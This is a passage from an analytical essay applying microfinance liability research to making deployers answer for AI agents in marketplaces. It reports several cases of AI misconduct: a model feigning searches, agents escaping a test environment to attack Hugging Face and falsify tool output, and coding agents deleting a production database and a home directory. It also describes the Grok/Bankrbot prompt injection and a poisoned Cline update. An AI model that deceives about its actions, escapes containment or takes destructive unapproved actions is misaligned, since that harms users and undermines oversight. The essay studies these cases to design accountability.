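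If g is 20 rupees and he is right 90% of the time, a bonus of just over 25 rupees is enough. If he is right 60% of the time, the bonus must be more than 100 rupees, twice the largest one on offer. If he is only guessing, no bonus is large enough. Poor solvers in the high-stakes group also brought more colleagues and fewer relatives, so the money influenced them, but they couldn't tell which colleagues were good. They may also have had fewer able friends to choose from.

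### What deployers know about their agents

A deployer vouching for its own agent knows some things that the operator cannot see. The logistics firm wrote the purchasing agent's instructions, set its spending limit and connected it to the stock records. If the instructions tell the agent to secure freight at any cost, the firm knows of a risk that the marketplace may miss. A deployer also normally decides how much memory, access to communication channels and delegated authority its agent gets. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with agents, concentrated on failures that arise when a language model is given these.

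The operator may know more than the deployer about the underlying model. An operator with thousands of agents in its marketplace can compare violation rates across models, much as the South African lender could consult a credit bureau, while a deployer sees only its own agents. Publishing these rates would improve every deployer's estimate of q.

Standard tests are a poor substitute. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), deployers naturally take a good benchmark score to mean that an agent is ready for use, although agents can score well in ways that won't carry over to real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked how well tests predicted the behaviour of new ChatGPT models. One common test uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate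 of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this test had predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Taking real conversations with an older model and having the new model write the next reply predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.

Even the better method badly underestimated one behavior. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and did so 21 times as often as the forecast implied. A sponsor that made an error of this size would estimate q at 1% when it was really 21%, and would vouch for an agent it should refuse.

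The replay method needs records of real use, which a deployer has after running an agent for some time but lacks when deploying its first. For agents that use tools, the tester also has to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues did this for coding agents with a second model that could consult the original session, the code and past tool responses. With all this material, another model could no longer tell the simulated sessions from real ones. The logistics firm has equivalent material for its purchasing agent, such as old orders, stock levels and replies from sellers, so it could run a more realistic test than the marketplace could.

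Rare violations are the hardest to test for. If the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a year, a 10% chance of at least one violation in the year means a rate of about one violation in 9,500 orders. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, the firm would need about 28,400 test orders in a row without a violation. At 10 cents each, these would cost $2,840, more than the access is worth.

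That calculation covers a violation the firm already knows to look for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, consider kinds of failure that have not yet appeared. They used records of real coding-agent sessions. With their method, a developer needed to test 3,045 sessions on average to be 95% confident that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. Most such failures would not break a marketplace's rules, but 10% per session is a much looser standard than 10% per year.

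The estimate can also go out of date. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found none that lets outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one described in its safety evaluation. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name. All nine companies offer dated or numbered versions, but a company can still change the filters or hidden instructions around a model. Faults can also change the service without customers seeing it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 episode in which errors at Anthropic misrouted up to 16% of requests for one Claude model, with no visible change for customers.

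If a change like this raises the purchasing agent's q from 5% to 20%, the firm's expected loss rises from $1,000 to $4,000 and it should withdraw its vouch. Chishti and colleagues recommend that deployers write their own tests, rerun them when a model changes, and block any update that fails. This works when the developer announces the change and keeps the old version available. Otherwise, the deployer has to repeat the tests on a schedule. The operator can help by letting sponsors withdraw at any time without penalty for what the agent does afterwards, as long as the agent's access ends at once.

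These studies measure how well tests predict failures, but none asked deployers to forecast their own agents' violations. A marketplace could test whether sponsors can screen out unsafe agents by using the South African design. It would announce a sanction to a random half of sponsors before they chose which agents to bring, then cancel it for some of them after the agents had joined. If those agents still behaved better than agents whose sponsors never expected a sanction, the sponsors must have chosen safer agents. I can't reliably estimate how large this effect would be, and the lending evidence doesn't provide a figure that would apply to agents.

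### Safe newcomers whom nobody knows

Sponsors who have to pay for their mistakes will avoid strangers, including safe ones. Suppose a start-up asks a freight broker to vouch for its agent. The agent has a 2% chance of causing a loss the broker must cover, which makes the broker's expected loss $400. But the broker knows only that half of such agents have a 2% chance and half have a 20% chance, so it would want a fee of at least $2,200 to cover the average expected loss. Access is worth $2,000 to the start-up, so the start-up stays out.

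Sponsors overlook good candidates even when they face no penalty for a mistake. Only about 10% of the South African borrowers who received a card referred anyone. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, by Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, reports that men in a recruitment drive in Malawi referred few women, although they could find qualified women when the employer asked for them. *The Formation of Job Referral Networks* reports that many people in a town in northern Ethiopia, where many employers hire through referrals, had no access to the networks that pass on news of jobs. A marketplace that admitted agents only if established members vouched for them would probably favour those members' business partners, and some of the firms left out would try to vouch for themselves under other names.

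The objection is much weaker when deployers vouch for their own agents, because a start-up doesn't need anyone else to vouch for it. But it still needs enough money to post any bond the marketplace requires. If the bond is $40,000, a start-up with $5,000 can't enter, however safe its agent is.

The marketplace can lower the bond for newcomers if it also limits the harm they can do. For example, it could cap a new agent's open orders so that a violation costs sellers at most $1,000. With a detection rate of 0.5, a $2,000 bond covers the expected harm. If this limited access is worth $100 to the start-up, the cutoff for q is still 10%. The marketplace can raise the cap after a period of good conduct, as microfinance lenders offer larger loans to borrowers who repay. It has to raise the bond at the same time, because a deployer planning a fraud can behave well on small orders until it can place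 large ones.

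## Whether liability makes sponsors supervise their agents

After vouching for an agent, a sponsor can still make a violation less likely by watching what the agent does and limiting what it can do. The sponsor bears the burden of this supervision, but much of the benefit goes to the other users of the shared system. Liability is meant to give the sponsor enough of a stake to supervise anyway.

### Why a cosigner keeps watch

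The argument comes from *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz 1990). A borrower can put her loan into a safe project or a risky one. The risky project pays more if it succeeds, but it fails more often and earns less on average. She would choose the safe project with her own money, but she may prefer the risky one with borrowed money because the bank bears the loss if it fails.

Suppose a borrower owes a bank $110 and can choose between two projects. The safe project pays $200 with probability 0.9, the risky one pays $255 with probability 0.6, and both pay nothing if they fail. The safe project earns $180 on average and the risky one $153, but after repaying her debt she expects to keep 0.9 × $90 = $81 from the safe project and 0.6 × $145 = $87 from the risky one. She chooses the risky one, and the bank's chance of repayment drops from 90% to 60%.

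If she and a neighbour cosign each other's loans, each pays $50 when her own project succeeds and the other's fails. If both choose the safe project, each expects to pay 0.9 × 0.1 × $50 = $4.50 for the other and keep $76.50. If both choose the risky one, each expects to pay $12 and keep $75. Both are therefore better off agreeing to choose the safe project.

Either borrower could still gain by breaking the agreement. A borrower who secretly switches to the risky project while her neighbour stays safe expects to keep $84. The switch raises her neighbour's expected payment from $4.50 to $18, so the neighbour would save an expected $13.50 by discovering and stopping it.

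Stiglitz assumes that neighbours learn about each other's projects at no cost, by living close together, and that a neighbour who discovers a risky project can force the borrower to give it up. If checking cost $20, a neighbour with $13.50 at stake wouldn't check.

### What supervision is worth to a sponsor

A deployer faces the same comparison. Let q₀ be the chance of a violation in a year without supervision, q₁ the chance with it, and m the yearly cost of supervising. A deployer that cares only about expected money supervises when

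(q₀ − q₁) × d × S > m.

If supervision cuts the chance of a violation by the purchasing agent from 10% to 4%, it saves the logistics firm 0.06 × 0.5 × $40,000 = $1,200 a year. The firm supervises only if supervision costs less than $1,200 a year.

As with screening, the firm has the right incentive to supervise if a violation costs sellers $20,000. If a violation costs them $60,000, supervision prevents $3,600 of harm on average, but the firm still won't spend more than $1,200 on it.

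The firm will also judge each precaution separately. Suppose a violation would cost it $20,000. A spending limit costs $100 a year and cuts the chance of a violation from 10% to 7%, and a weekly review of the agent's records costs $900 and cuts it further, to 4%. Each precaution saves an expected $600 a year, so the firm does best to set the limit and skip the review, even though the two together save $1,200 and cost $1,000.

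### The Philippine trials

The Green Bank trials in the Philippines tested whether liability for other people's loans makes borrowers supervise one another well enough to improve repayment. Giné and Karlan (2014) report both in full in *Group versus individual liability*. A lending centre usually began with 15 to 30 women from one village, who divided themselves into groups of five. If a woman missed a payment, her group had to cover it, and if the group couldn't, the whole centre had to.

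Between August 2004 and May 2005, the bank told members of 80 of its 169 centres on Leyte that they were no longer liable for one another's loans. Researchers often saw members clap at the news.

The cleanest test of supervision uses 2,985 loans that the bank issued before the conversion date and were due after it. The bank had already chosen these borrowers and set the size of their loans, so the rule could affect repayment only through what people did afterwards. About 1% of the loans had money overdue on the due date. The conversion raised this share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Thirty days later, almost nothing was overdue in either kind of centre.

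The result for all loans to the original members over nearly three years is similar but less precise. On average, 0.2% of the balance was overdue on the due date, and the estimated effect of the conversion was a fall of 0.1 percentage points, give or take 0.2. About 3.1% of loans had something overdue 30 days later. Giné and Karlan report in their text that the conversion lowered this share by 1.1 points, give or take 2.2, but their table shows a rise of 1.1 points. If the table is right, the results are compatible with a rise of 3.3 points, which would double the share of late loans, though the sums overdue were tiny either way.

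Members did supervise one another less. In a survey about a year after the first conversions, women in converted centres were worse at saying how many payments others had missed. New members also became about 6 percentage points less accurate at predicting who would miss a payment next. Loan officers may have taken over some of the supervision, since women who left converted centres were less likely to have been pressured to leave by other members and more likely to have been pressured by an officer. But the officers' diaries for one week show no significant increase in the time they spent on these centres.

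Individual liability also made the centres more attractive. Converted centres had about 2.8 more active borrowers than they would otherwise have had, compared with an average of 15.4, and they were 13.7 percentage points less likely to close. New borrowers there reported less difficulty making payments than new borrowers in the other centres, which suggests some safe borrowers had stayed away because they didn't want to pay for others. Average loans were smaller, so total lending did not rise significantly.

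In the second trial, the bank randomly assigned 124 villages it was considering entering to group liability (43 villages), individual liability (41), or group liability for the first loan only (40). It opened centres in 27, 23 and 18 of them, respectively. Across these centres, 6.8% of loans still had an amount overdue 30 days after the due date. Compared with group liability, the rate was 1.8 percentage points lower with individual liability and 1.5 points lower with group liability for the first loan only, but neither difference is statistically significant.

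This trial is weaker evidence that liability is unnecessary. Some officers refused to lend without guarantors in villages they considered risky, so the villages with individual liability may have been safer. Officers also spent 90 minutes more a week on repayment in each centre with individual liability, a large difference given that the average across all centres was 108 minutes. Giné and Karlan suggest in an earlier version of the paper, *Group versus Individual Liability* (2009), that this extra work may be why repayment was no worse. The bank may have replaced the borrowers' supervision with its own, at its own expense. A marketplace that released deployers from liability might also have to supervise the agents itself and bear the expense.

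### Why the meetings matter

Both trials kept the weekly meetings, where every woman made her payment in front of the others. A borrower with individual liability could still lose face, and neighbours who saw her miss a payment might refuse to lend her money later. The trials therefore show that a duty to pay for others adds little when repayment is already public. Neither trial tested what would happen if borrowers paid in private and had no duty to pay for one another.

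The duty to contribute may also have been weak to begin with. *Group versus Individual Liability* (Giné and Karlan 2006), the first report on the Leyte trial, says that the bank enforced it, but the 2009 version says that each officer decided whether to do so. Both report that the bank went on lending to members in good standing while others in their group were in default. Green Bank therefore hardly used the threat of withholding loans because of a neighbour's default, so converting a centre removed little more than the duty to contribute.

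Results for women with weak social ties support the idea that concern for reputation helped keep members repaying. Giné and Karlan asked members in public which of the others were relatives, childhood friends, business contacts or people they visited every week. After the conversion, women with few such ties became more likely to fall behind than similar women who still had group liability. They may have had less to lose from embarrassment. Alternatively, trustworthy people may both make more friends and repay more reliably, in which case the ties themselves had no effect on repayment.

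*Social Connections and Group Banking* (Karlan, 2007) helps to separate these explanations. It studied a lender in Peru that formed borrowing groups almost at random, so members had little influence over whom they joined. Those who happened to live closer to their fellow members, or to share their culture, repaid more. Trustworthy people would have been no more likely than others to have these ties, so the result suggests that the ties themselves improved repayment. But everyone in the study had joint liability, so the results don't show whether ties would have worked as well without it.

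Two other comparisons of group and individual loans changed more than one thing at a time.

| Place | Comparison | What else differed | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, existing centres | Group liability removed from some centres | Savings rules | No clear change |
| Philippines, new villages | Group, individual or mixed liability | Where officers lent and how long they spent collecting | No clear difference |
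| Mongolia | Group or individual loans | Collateral and place of payment | No difference |
| India | Switch from individual to group liability | Interest rate, instalments and method of payment | Fewer missed payments |

In rural Mongolia, borrowers with individual loans had to provide collateral and make repayments at a branch instead of at a group meeting. The collateral may have made up for the missing group. However, *The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2015) found that access to group loans increased women's entrepreneurship and household food consumption, while individual loans had no significant effect on poverty. The trial's registry entry (Attanasio, 2014) also reports that group borrowers became less likely to give money to relatives and friends, while individual borrowers became more likely to. Joint liability may therefore have discouraged women from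 spending their loans outside their businesses, an effect that repayment figures alone would not show.

The evidence most favourable to joint liability comes from India. In *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance*, Carpena, Cole and colleagues (2013) studied a lender that switched from individual to group liability and found that borrowers missed fewer payments afterwards. Giné and Karlan point out that the lender changed other terms at the same time, and those changes may have caused the improvement.

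The findings are compatible if liability for others matters mainly when nothing else makes borrowers repay. Philippine borrowers had public meetings and active loan officers, and individual borrowers in Mongolia had pledged collateral. In South Africa, referred friends repaid the lender individually, and rewarding referrers for repayment cut write-offs by about 10 percentage points. This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it by removing the meetings and the liability separately.

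### Reputation without a lasting identity

If public repayment disciplines borrowers, a public record of violations might discipline agents. But the Filipino women couldn't escape their reputations without leaving their villages. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat, abandon its name and start again. In the model the agent makes the choice, but a deployer that controls the agent and keeps the proceeds faces the same calculation.

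In the model, an agent with a longer and better record attracts more business. An honest agent earns a fee on that business, while a dishonest one can steal part of the money it handles, pay to re-enter the market, and start again with almost no reputation. A good record therefore gives the agent more future business to protect and more money to steal.

The figures from one of their simulations can be scaled so that the most reputable agent handles $100,000 each period. The agent can earn a 6% fee or steal 70%, and it values income one period later at 90% of income now. Honest work earns $6,000 a period, which is worth $6,000 / 0.1 = $60,000 in total. Theft yields $70,000. If re-entry costs $5,000 and the agent's new business starts at $1,000 a period and never grows, cheating is worth $65,540, so the agent cheats.

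An agent that handles only $10,000 would stay honest, since cheating is worth $2,540 and honest work $6,000. With these figures, cheating becomes more profitable once the agent handles more than about $44,600. A marketplace that trusts agents with larger orders as their records improve could therefore be giving them more reason to cheat. If an agent is more patient, and values next period's income at 95% instead of 90%, honest work at the top of the market is worth $120,000, far more than it could steal. The calculation also assumes that reputations change very slowly. An agent that could quickly rebuild its business under a new name would have more reason to cheat.

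A bond can reverse the result by making honest work worth more than cheating. If the agent has to pledge 30 cents for each dollar of business, and tying up that money costs it 3% a period, cheating at the top of the market is worth about $35,500 and honest work is worth $51,000.

Gatta and colleagues also find that, in their model, an honest agent provides lower-quality service when the bond is larger, because the cost of tying up money makes extra business less profitable. They recommend the smallest bond that prevents cheating. A marketplace could also reduce this cost by paying interest on bonds.

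The model assumes that the market always punishes cheating, and it covers deliberate theft but not accidents. The model strengthens the case for attaching the record and the bond to the deployer instead of the agent. In the example without a bond, re-entry would have to cost more than about $10,500 to deter the largest agents from cheating. Registering a new company may well cost less than that, so the marketplace would also need to know who owns the company.

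### What a deployer can do that a neighbour can't

A neighbour who worries about a loan can visit, ask questions, complain or threaten to shame the borrower. A deployer has more direct means of controlling an agent, and several of them work without anyone watching.

Permissions determine which actions an agent can take. The marketplace forbids agents to place orders that they intend to cancel, so the logistics firm could require an employee to approve every cancellation. The agent could still reserve goods by mistake, but it couldn't release them without approval. Legitimate cancellations would take longer. A spending limit is cruder and doesn't prevent violations, but it caps the damage from those the firm didn't foresee.

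Logs of an agent's actions make it possible to discover a problem, but reading them is expensive. Suppose the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a year and an employee who costs $30 an hour needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would cost $1,500, which is more than the $1,200 the firm would save if the checks cut the chance of a violation from 10% to 4%. Checking only the 200 largest would cost $300, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a violation by more than 1.5 percentage points.

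A deployer can end a risky course of action at once by shutting the agent down, a power that Stiglitz had to assume neighbours had. Shutdown helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. If a faulty agent places one bad order a minute and the firm reads the log at the end of an eight-hour day, the agent will have placed 480 bad orders. A person could approve each order in advance, but this would remove much of the reason for using an agent. The firm could instead have software stop the agent when it exceeds a set number of orders or cancellations in an hour.

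The form of the sanction affects how quickly the firm acts. If the marketplace charges $40,000 for the whole episode, the firm saves nothing by stopping the agent after ten bad orders instead of 480. A charge that rises with the number of bad orders, or a discount for a deployer that stops its agent and reports the problem, would give the firm a reason to act quickly. Without such a discount, the firm may prefer to hide the problem. If deleting records cut the chance of detection from 50% to 20%, it would save the firm 0.10 × 0.3 × $40,000 = $1,200 a year, as much as honest supervision would.

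Social pressure does not work on the agent. This is a loss because a borrower who fears embarrassment will try to avoid it even in situations nobody foresaw, while a restriction on an agent covers only the cases its deployer thought of. A marketplace can still put pressure on the deployer's managers by publishing violations under firms' names, much as the weekly meeting does for borrowers, if customers or colleagues pay attention.

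A borrower's ordinary liability for her own loan therefore carries over best to deployers, since a deployer controls its agent much as she controls the money. The case for making the logistics firm liable for four other firms' agents is much weaker, because the firm can neither restrict those agents nor shame them. A freight broker that vouches for the purchasing agent has the same problem unless its contract with the logistics firm lets it read the agent's logs and suspend the agent's access.

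## Proving a violation and tracing it to a sponsor

A bank can easily tell when a borrower misses a loan payment, because the contract states the amount, the due date and her name. Nobody disputes that she missed it, though the bank may want to know why.

A marketplace that suspects an agent of cheating has more to establish. Someone has to notice the harm, which a seller may mistake for an ordinary cancellation. The operator then has to decide whether the agent broke a rule. This is difficult when the rule bans orders that the agent intends to cancel, because nobody can observe the intention. The operator also has to find out which agent placed the order and who vouched for that agent. At any of these steps, the operator may miss a violation or blame a sponsor whose agent did nothing wrong.

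### How false accusations weaken deterrence

Compare a careless sponsor whose agent commits a violation during the year with a blameless sponsor whose agent doesn't. The operator sanctions the careless one with probability d and, by mistake, the blameless one with probability f. Avoiding a violation therefore saves a sponsor only

d × S − f × S = (d − f) × S.

With a sanction S of $40,000, d = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the saving is $18,000, and a blameless sponsor loses $2,000 on average. If f rises to 0.3, the saving falls to $8,000 and the blameless sponsor's average loss rises to $12,000. Raising the sanction to $90,000 would restore the $18,000 saving, but a blameless sponsor would lose $27,000 on average.

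False accusations also make supervision less worthwhile. Cutting the chance of a violation from 10% to 4% is worth $1,200 a year to the logistics firm if the operator makes no false accusations, $1,080 if f is 0.05, and $480 if f is 0.3.

The effect on entry is worse. If access is worth $2,000 a year, a firm whose agent never commits a violation just breaks even when f is 0.05. When f is 0.3, access must be worth more than $12,000 a year to justify sponsoring even the safest agent. The deployers who stay are those who gain most from access, including any who plan to cheat.

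Even a small f can produce many wrongful sanctions, because most agents don't commit violations. If 10 of 100 agents commit a violation, the operator correctly sanctions about five sponsors. With f at 0.05, it also sanctions four or five of the 90 sponsors whose agents did nothing wrong.

### Money in escrow behind a promise

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a system that settles claims by checking an agent's records. The company operating an agent registers a promise, for example, that its email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. It backs the promise with money held in escrow by a program on a blockchain, and can't change the promise afterwards. It might deposit 1 ETH, a unit of cryptocurrency, and offer to pay 0.1 ETH for each proven violation. This is closer to a deployer vouching for its own agent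 than any of the four schemes described earlier, although the money goes to the agent's user, not to strangers the agent harms.

While the agent works, software records each tool use, its result, and any permission the user gave. It also sends the user signed codes computed from the records, so that if anyone alters the records, they no longer match the codes. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and posts a bond, which the company keeps if the claim fails. The company then has three days to send the records to an independent verifier, who compares them with the codes and checks whether they show a violation of the promise. If the records are missing or don't match the codes, the user receives the same payment as for a violation.

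That rule removes the logistics firm's reason to delete records, which would otherwise save it $1,200 a year. The rule also matters because agents may falsify records themselves. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the attack, which found that agents had altered their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

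Hua and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions meant to make an agent send them money or data. In τ³-bench, agents serve airline and retail customers under a company's rules, and in ClawsBench, they do office tasks. For the last two, the researchers also tried agents that recorded facts such as a customer's consent in a separate, structured form instead of leaving them in the conversation.

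| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught from original records | Caught from structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 93.4% | Not tested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8%, using AgentDojo's original result |

False alarms rose slightly, from 6.7% to 7.4% of the 298 runs without a violation. In one case, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the message. The system raised an alarm because the address wasn't on its structured list.

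The 79.8% figure is probably too high for a marketplace. AgentDojo supplies 60% of the violations, and most of those are easy to define, since money or data went to the wrong place. The rules in τ³-bench, such as checking that an order is eligible for cancellation, are more like a marketplace's, and the system missed four in ten violations of those rules even with structured records. The labels are also imperfect. Language models decided which τ³-bench and ClawsBench runs contained violations, and human reviewers agreed with the models on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

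Better records still look worth having. If the overall rates applied to the marketplace, avoiding a violation would save $28,960 with structured records, up from $22,760, while a blameless sponsor's expected loss would rise only from $2,680 to $2,960. These figures assume that a verifier examines each sponsor's records once. If sellers report only half of all violations, d falls to about 0.4. If the marketplace ran the check on all 1,000 of the purchasing agent's orders, it could expect about 74 false alarms a year, so it would do better to open the records only after a complaint, as Hua and colleagues do.

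The system covers only rules that software can check. Software can't check whether an agent meant to cancel an order when it placed it, so the marketplace would have to replace its ban on such orders with something like a limit of five cancellations a month, counting only orders for which the seller had already set goods aside. A dishonest firm could then safely cancel four orders a month, and an honest firm could break the limit because its own customers cancelled.

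### Strict and fault-based sanctions

Suppose the operator has proved that the purchasing agent broke a rule, and the logistics firm shows that it took every sensible precaution. The firm still pays under a strict rule, but under a fault-based rule it pays only if it fell short of a stated standard of care, such as setting a spending limit and keeping logs.

A fault-based rule can give sponsors a stronger reason to be careful. If there are no false accusations, supervision lowers the firm's expected payment under the strict rule from $2,000 a year to $800, saving it $1,200, as before. Under a fault-based rule, if the operator judges care perfectly, a careful firm pays nothing and saves the full $2,000.

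That advantage disappears if the operator judges care badly. If it finds fault with 70% of careless firms and 30% of careful ones, a careless firm expects to pay $1,400 and a careful one $240, so care saves $1,160. A firm under a fault-based rule also gains nothing from a precaution that the standard omits, even if it would work better than those the standard lists. The strict rule is usually better for a marketplace that can see an order but not how a firm supervises its agent.

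In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) set out a law-and-economics argument for holding liable whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. They note that it favours holding the companies that provide agents liable, because users may be unable to recognise or repair a defect. In the marketplace, the argument would make different parties liable for different failures, because the logistics firm can set a spending limit at the lowest cost but only the developer can repair the model.

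### Four hard cases

The choice of rule matters most when something other than the sponsor's carelessness caused the harm.

| Cause of the harm | Who pays under a strict rule | Who pays under a fault-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone planted text that misled the agent | The agent's sponsor | The sponsor if its protections were poor, otherwise whoever planted the text |
| Two agents obeyed the rules but did harm together | Both sponsors if the rule covers the joint result, otherwise nobody | Nobody, unless a sponsor ignored a danger it could foresee |
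| An impostor used the agent's identity | The sponsor, if it answers for everything done under that identity | The sponsor if it guarded the identity badly, otherwise the impostor |
| The model had a flaw | The agent's sponsor | The sponsor if it ignored a known flaw, otherwise the developer if it has vouched too |

Planted text has already cost people money. In a case that Hua and colleagues describe, an attacker had the chatbot Grok decode a message in Morse code and pass the hidden instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. A payment rule in their system would depend only on the amount and the recipient, so a transfer could break it regardless of how the attacker had persuaded the agent. This gives sponsors a reason to make agents harder to mislead, but it also lets a user deliberately provoke a violation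 and collect the sanction. To avoid rewarding this, a marketplace could hold the sanction until it had checked that the complaining seller did not plant the text.

The planted material can also arrive through a tool the deployer trusts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers got a malicious package into an official update of Cline, a coding assistant. Developers who had authorised Cline to act for them thus gave the same authority to a second agent they had never evaluated. Under a strict rule they would be liable for what it did, although few could have inspected the update before installing it.

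When two agents cause harm together, neither may be faulty. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) points out that nobody manufactures such a combination, so a rule that requires a defective component would not apply. Suppose a seller has 1,000 boxes and each agent may reserve up to 600. The purchasing agent reserves 600 and another firm's agent reserves the remaining 400. Both stay within the limit, but a hospital can't get any boxes.

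Researchers who study failures in teams of agents define responsibility in different ways, which lead to different answers here. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) assigns a failure to the agent that was acting when it became inevitable. Here that is the other firm's agent, but only because it ordered second. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for a step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and allows that there may be several. A smaller reservation by either agent would have left boxes for the hospital. The marketplace could solve the problem without sanctioning anyone by limiting total reservations to 800.

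If agents sign their orders with a secret key, a stranger can't impersonate the purchasing agent just by copying its name, though a thief who steals the key still can. Making the firm pay for everything signed with its key encourages it to protect the key, but the operator still needs to find the thief.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why tracing an agent to its owner is difficult. The victim sees what the agent does but not whose it is, while the company that hosts the model has records linked to a customer's account but doesn't see the harm. When Hugging Face was attacked, it detected the intruder, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own test. Nobody knew the two were connected until the investigations met.

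Chocron and colleagues' solution is to plant a harmless marker. The marketplace could put an unusual reference code in a message to the suspect agent and ask model companies which account processed that code in the next few minutes. The logistics firm is cleared if the account belongs to someone else. An impostor might filter out strange codes, so they instead use a distinctive combination of features that the agent needs for its task, such as the subject and layout of a web page. The method requires the model company's cooperation, and it can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on private hardware.

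The logistics firm is in a weak position when the model is flawed, because the firm cannot inspect or repair it. The failure may even result from a change the model's developer makes during a task. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, an automatic switch to another Claude model may have contributed to the deletion.

Under a strict rule, the firm would pay and then try to recover the money from the developer. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit their liability to twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Under such terms, a firm that pays $100 a month for its model could recover at most $1,200 of a $40,000 sanction. A marketplace that wants developers to share the loss has to make them vouch for the agent too.

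### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent came from Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it found a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS's founder gave his account about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

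The agent searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete data. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings.

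At least four parties could have prevented the deletion. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it. Cursor advertised safeguards against destructive commands, but they did not stop this one. Anthropic trained the model that issued the delete command without approval. Railway accepted the command without requiring confirmation.

PocketOS and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not be limited to particular tasks or environments. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab also acknowledges that someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion by direct command took effect immediately.

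Railway had at least documented this difference. *Postgress volume lost* (2026) is a thread about a volume that another customer lost eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. In it, a Railway employee quotes the warning that such a command permanently deletes all the data. The warning supports Railway's case that PocketOS could have known the risk, but it also shows that Railway knew its direct commands lacked a protection it offered elsewhere.

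If PocketOS had vouched for the agent on Railway, it would be liable under a strict rule. The sanction would give it little extra reason to protect its own database, but more reason to protect its customers, who were also harmed. Under a fault-based rule, PocketOS could point out that it used a leading model and gave it explicit safety rules. Railway could answer that written instructions don't prevent an agent from using a powerful token. Railway would then be judging an incident that its own design helped cause.

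Crane's most striking evidence is a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model writes such explanations on request and they may be wrong. A record of the command is more useful. Hua and colleagues' system could show that an agent had run a command without approval, though it generally can't check what such a command did afterwards.

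The size of the loss also changed. When Crane wrote his account, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway could not say whether it could recover anything newer. Railway later recovered the whole database, so a sanction based on the damage known on the first day would have charged for the permanent loss of three months of bookings.

### Appeals and automatic slashing

To appeal effectively, a sponsor needs records of what happened, a judge with no stake in the outcome, and time to prepare a case.

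The most useful record shows where the agent departed from its task. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts use the log of exchanges between a person and an agent for this purpose. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. The log would show whether the agent ever asked him to approve the sponsorship.

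A judge can trust some records more than others. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) would let a claim proceed without a judge only if the database or cloud provider has signed the evidence, or if anyone can check it using public records. If only the deployer's software has signed it, the claim would go to arbitration. The proposed system would also try to repair the damage before paying anything, then charge only for the remaining loss, an approach that would have suited the PocketOS case.

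A neutral judge can still reach a different verdict depending on who appears in the case. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people blamed a human more than an AI system for the same action. They also saw the developer as an important cause, which made them blame the user much less. A marketplace jury that hears only about the logistics firm and its agent may therefore be harsher on the firm than one that also hears about the model.

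Automatic slashing is hardest to reconcile with allowing time for review. Hua and colleagues' verifier checks 10,000 records in about a third of a second, and the money is then transferred without a further hearing. Microsoft's Agent Hypervisor slashes as soon as its software identifies the agent at fault. This speed stops a sponsor from withdrawing its bond and disappearing, but a mistaken verdict also takes effect before anyone can correct it.

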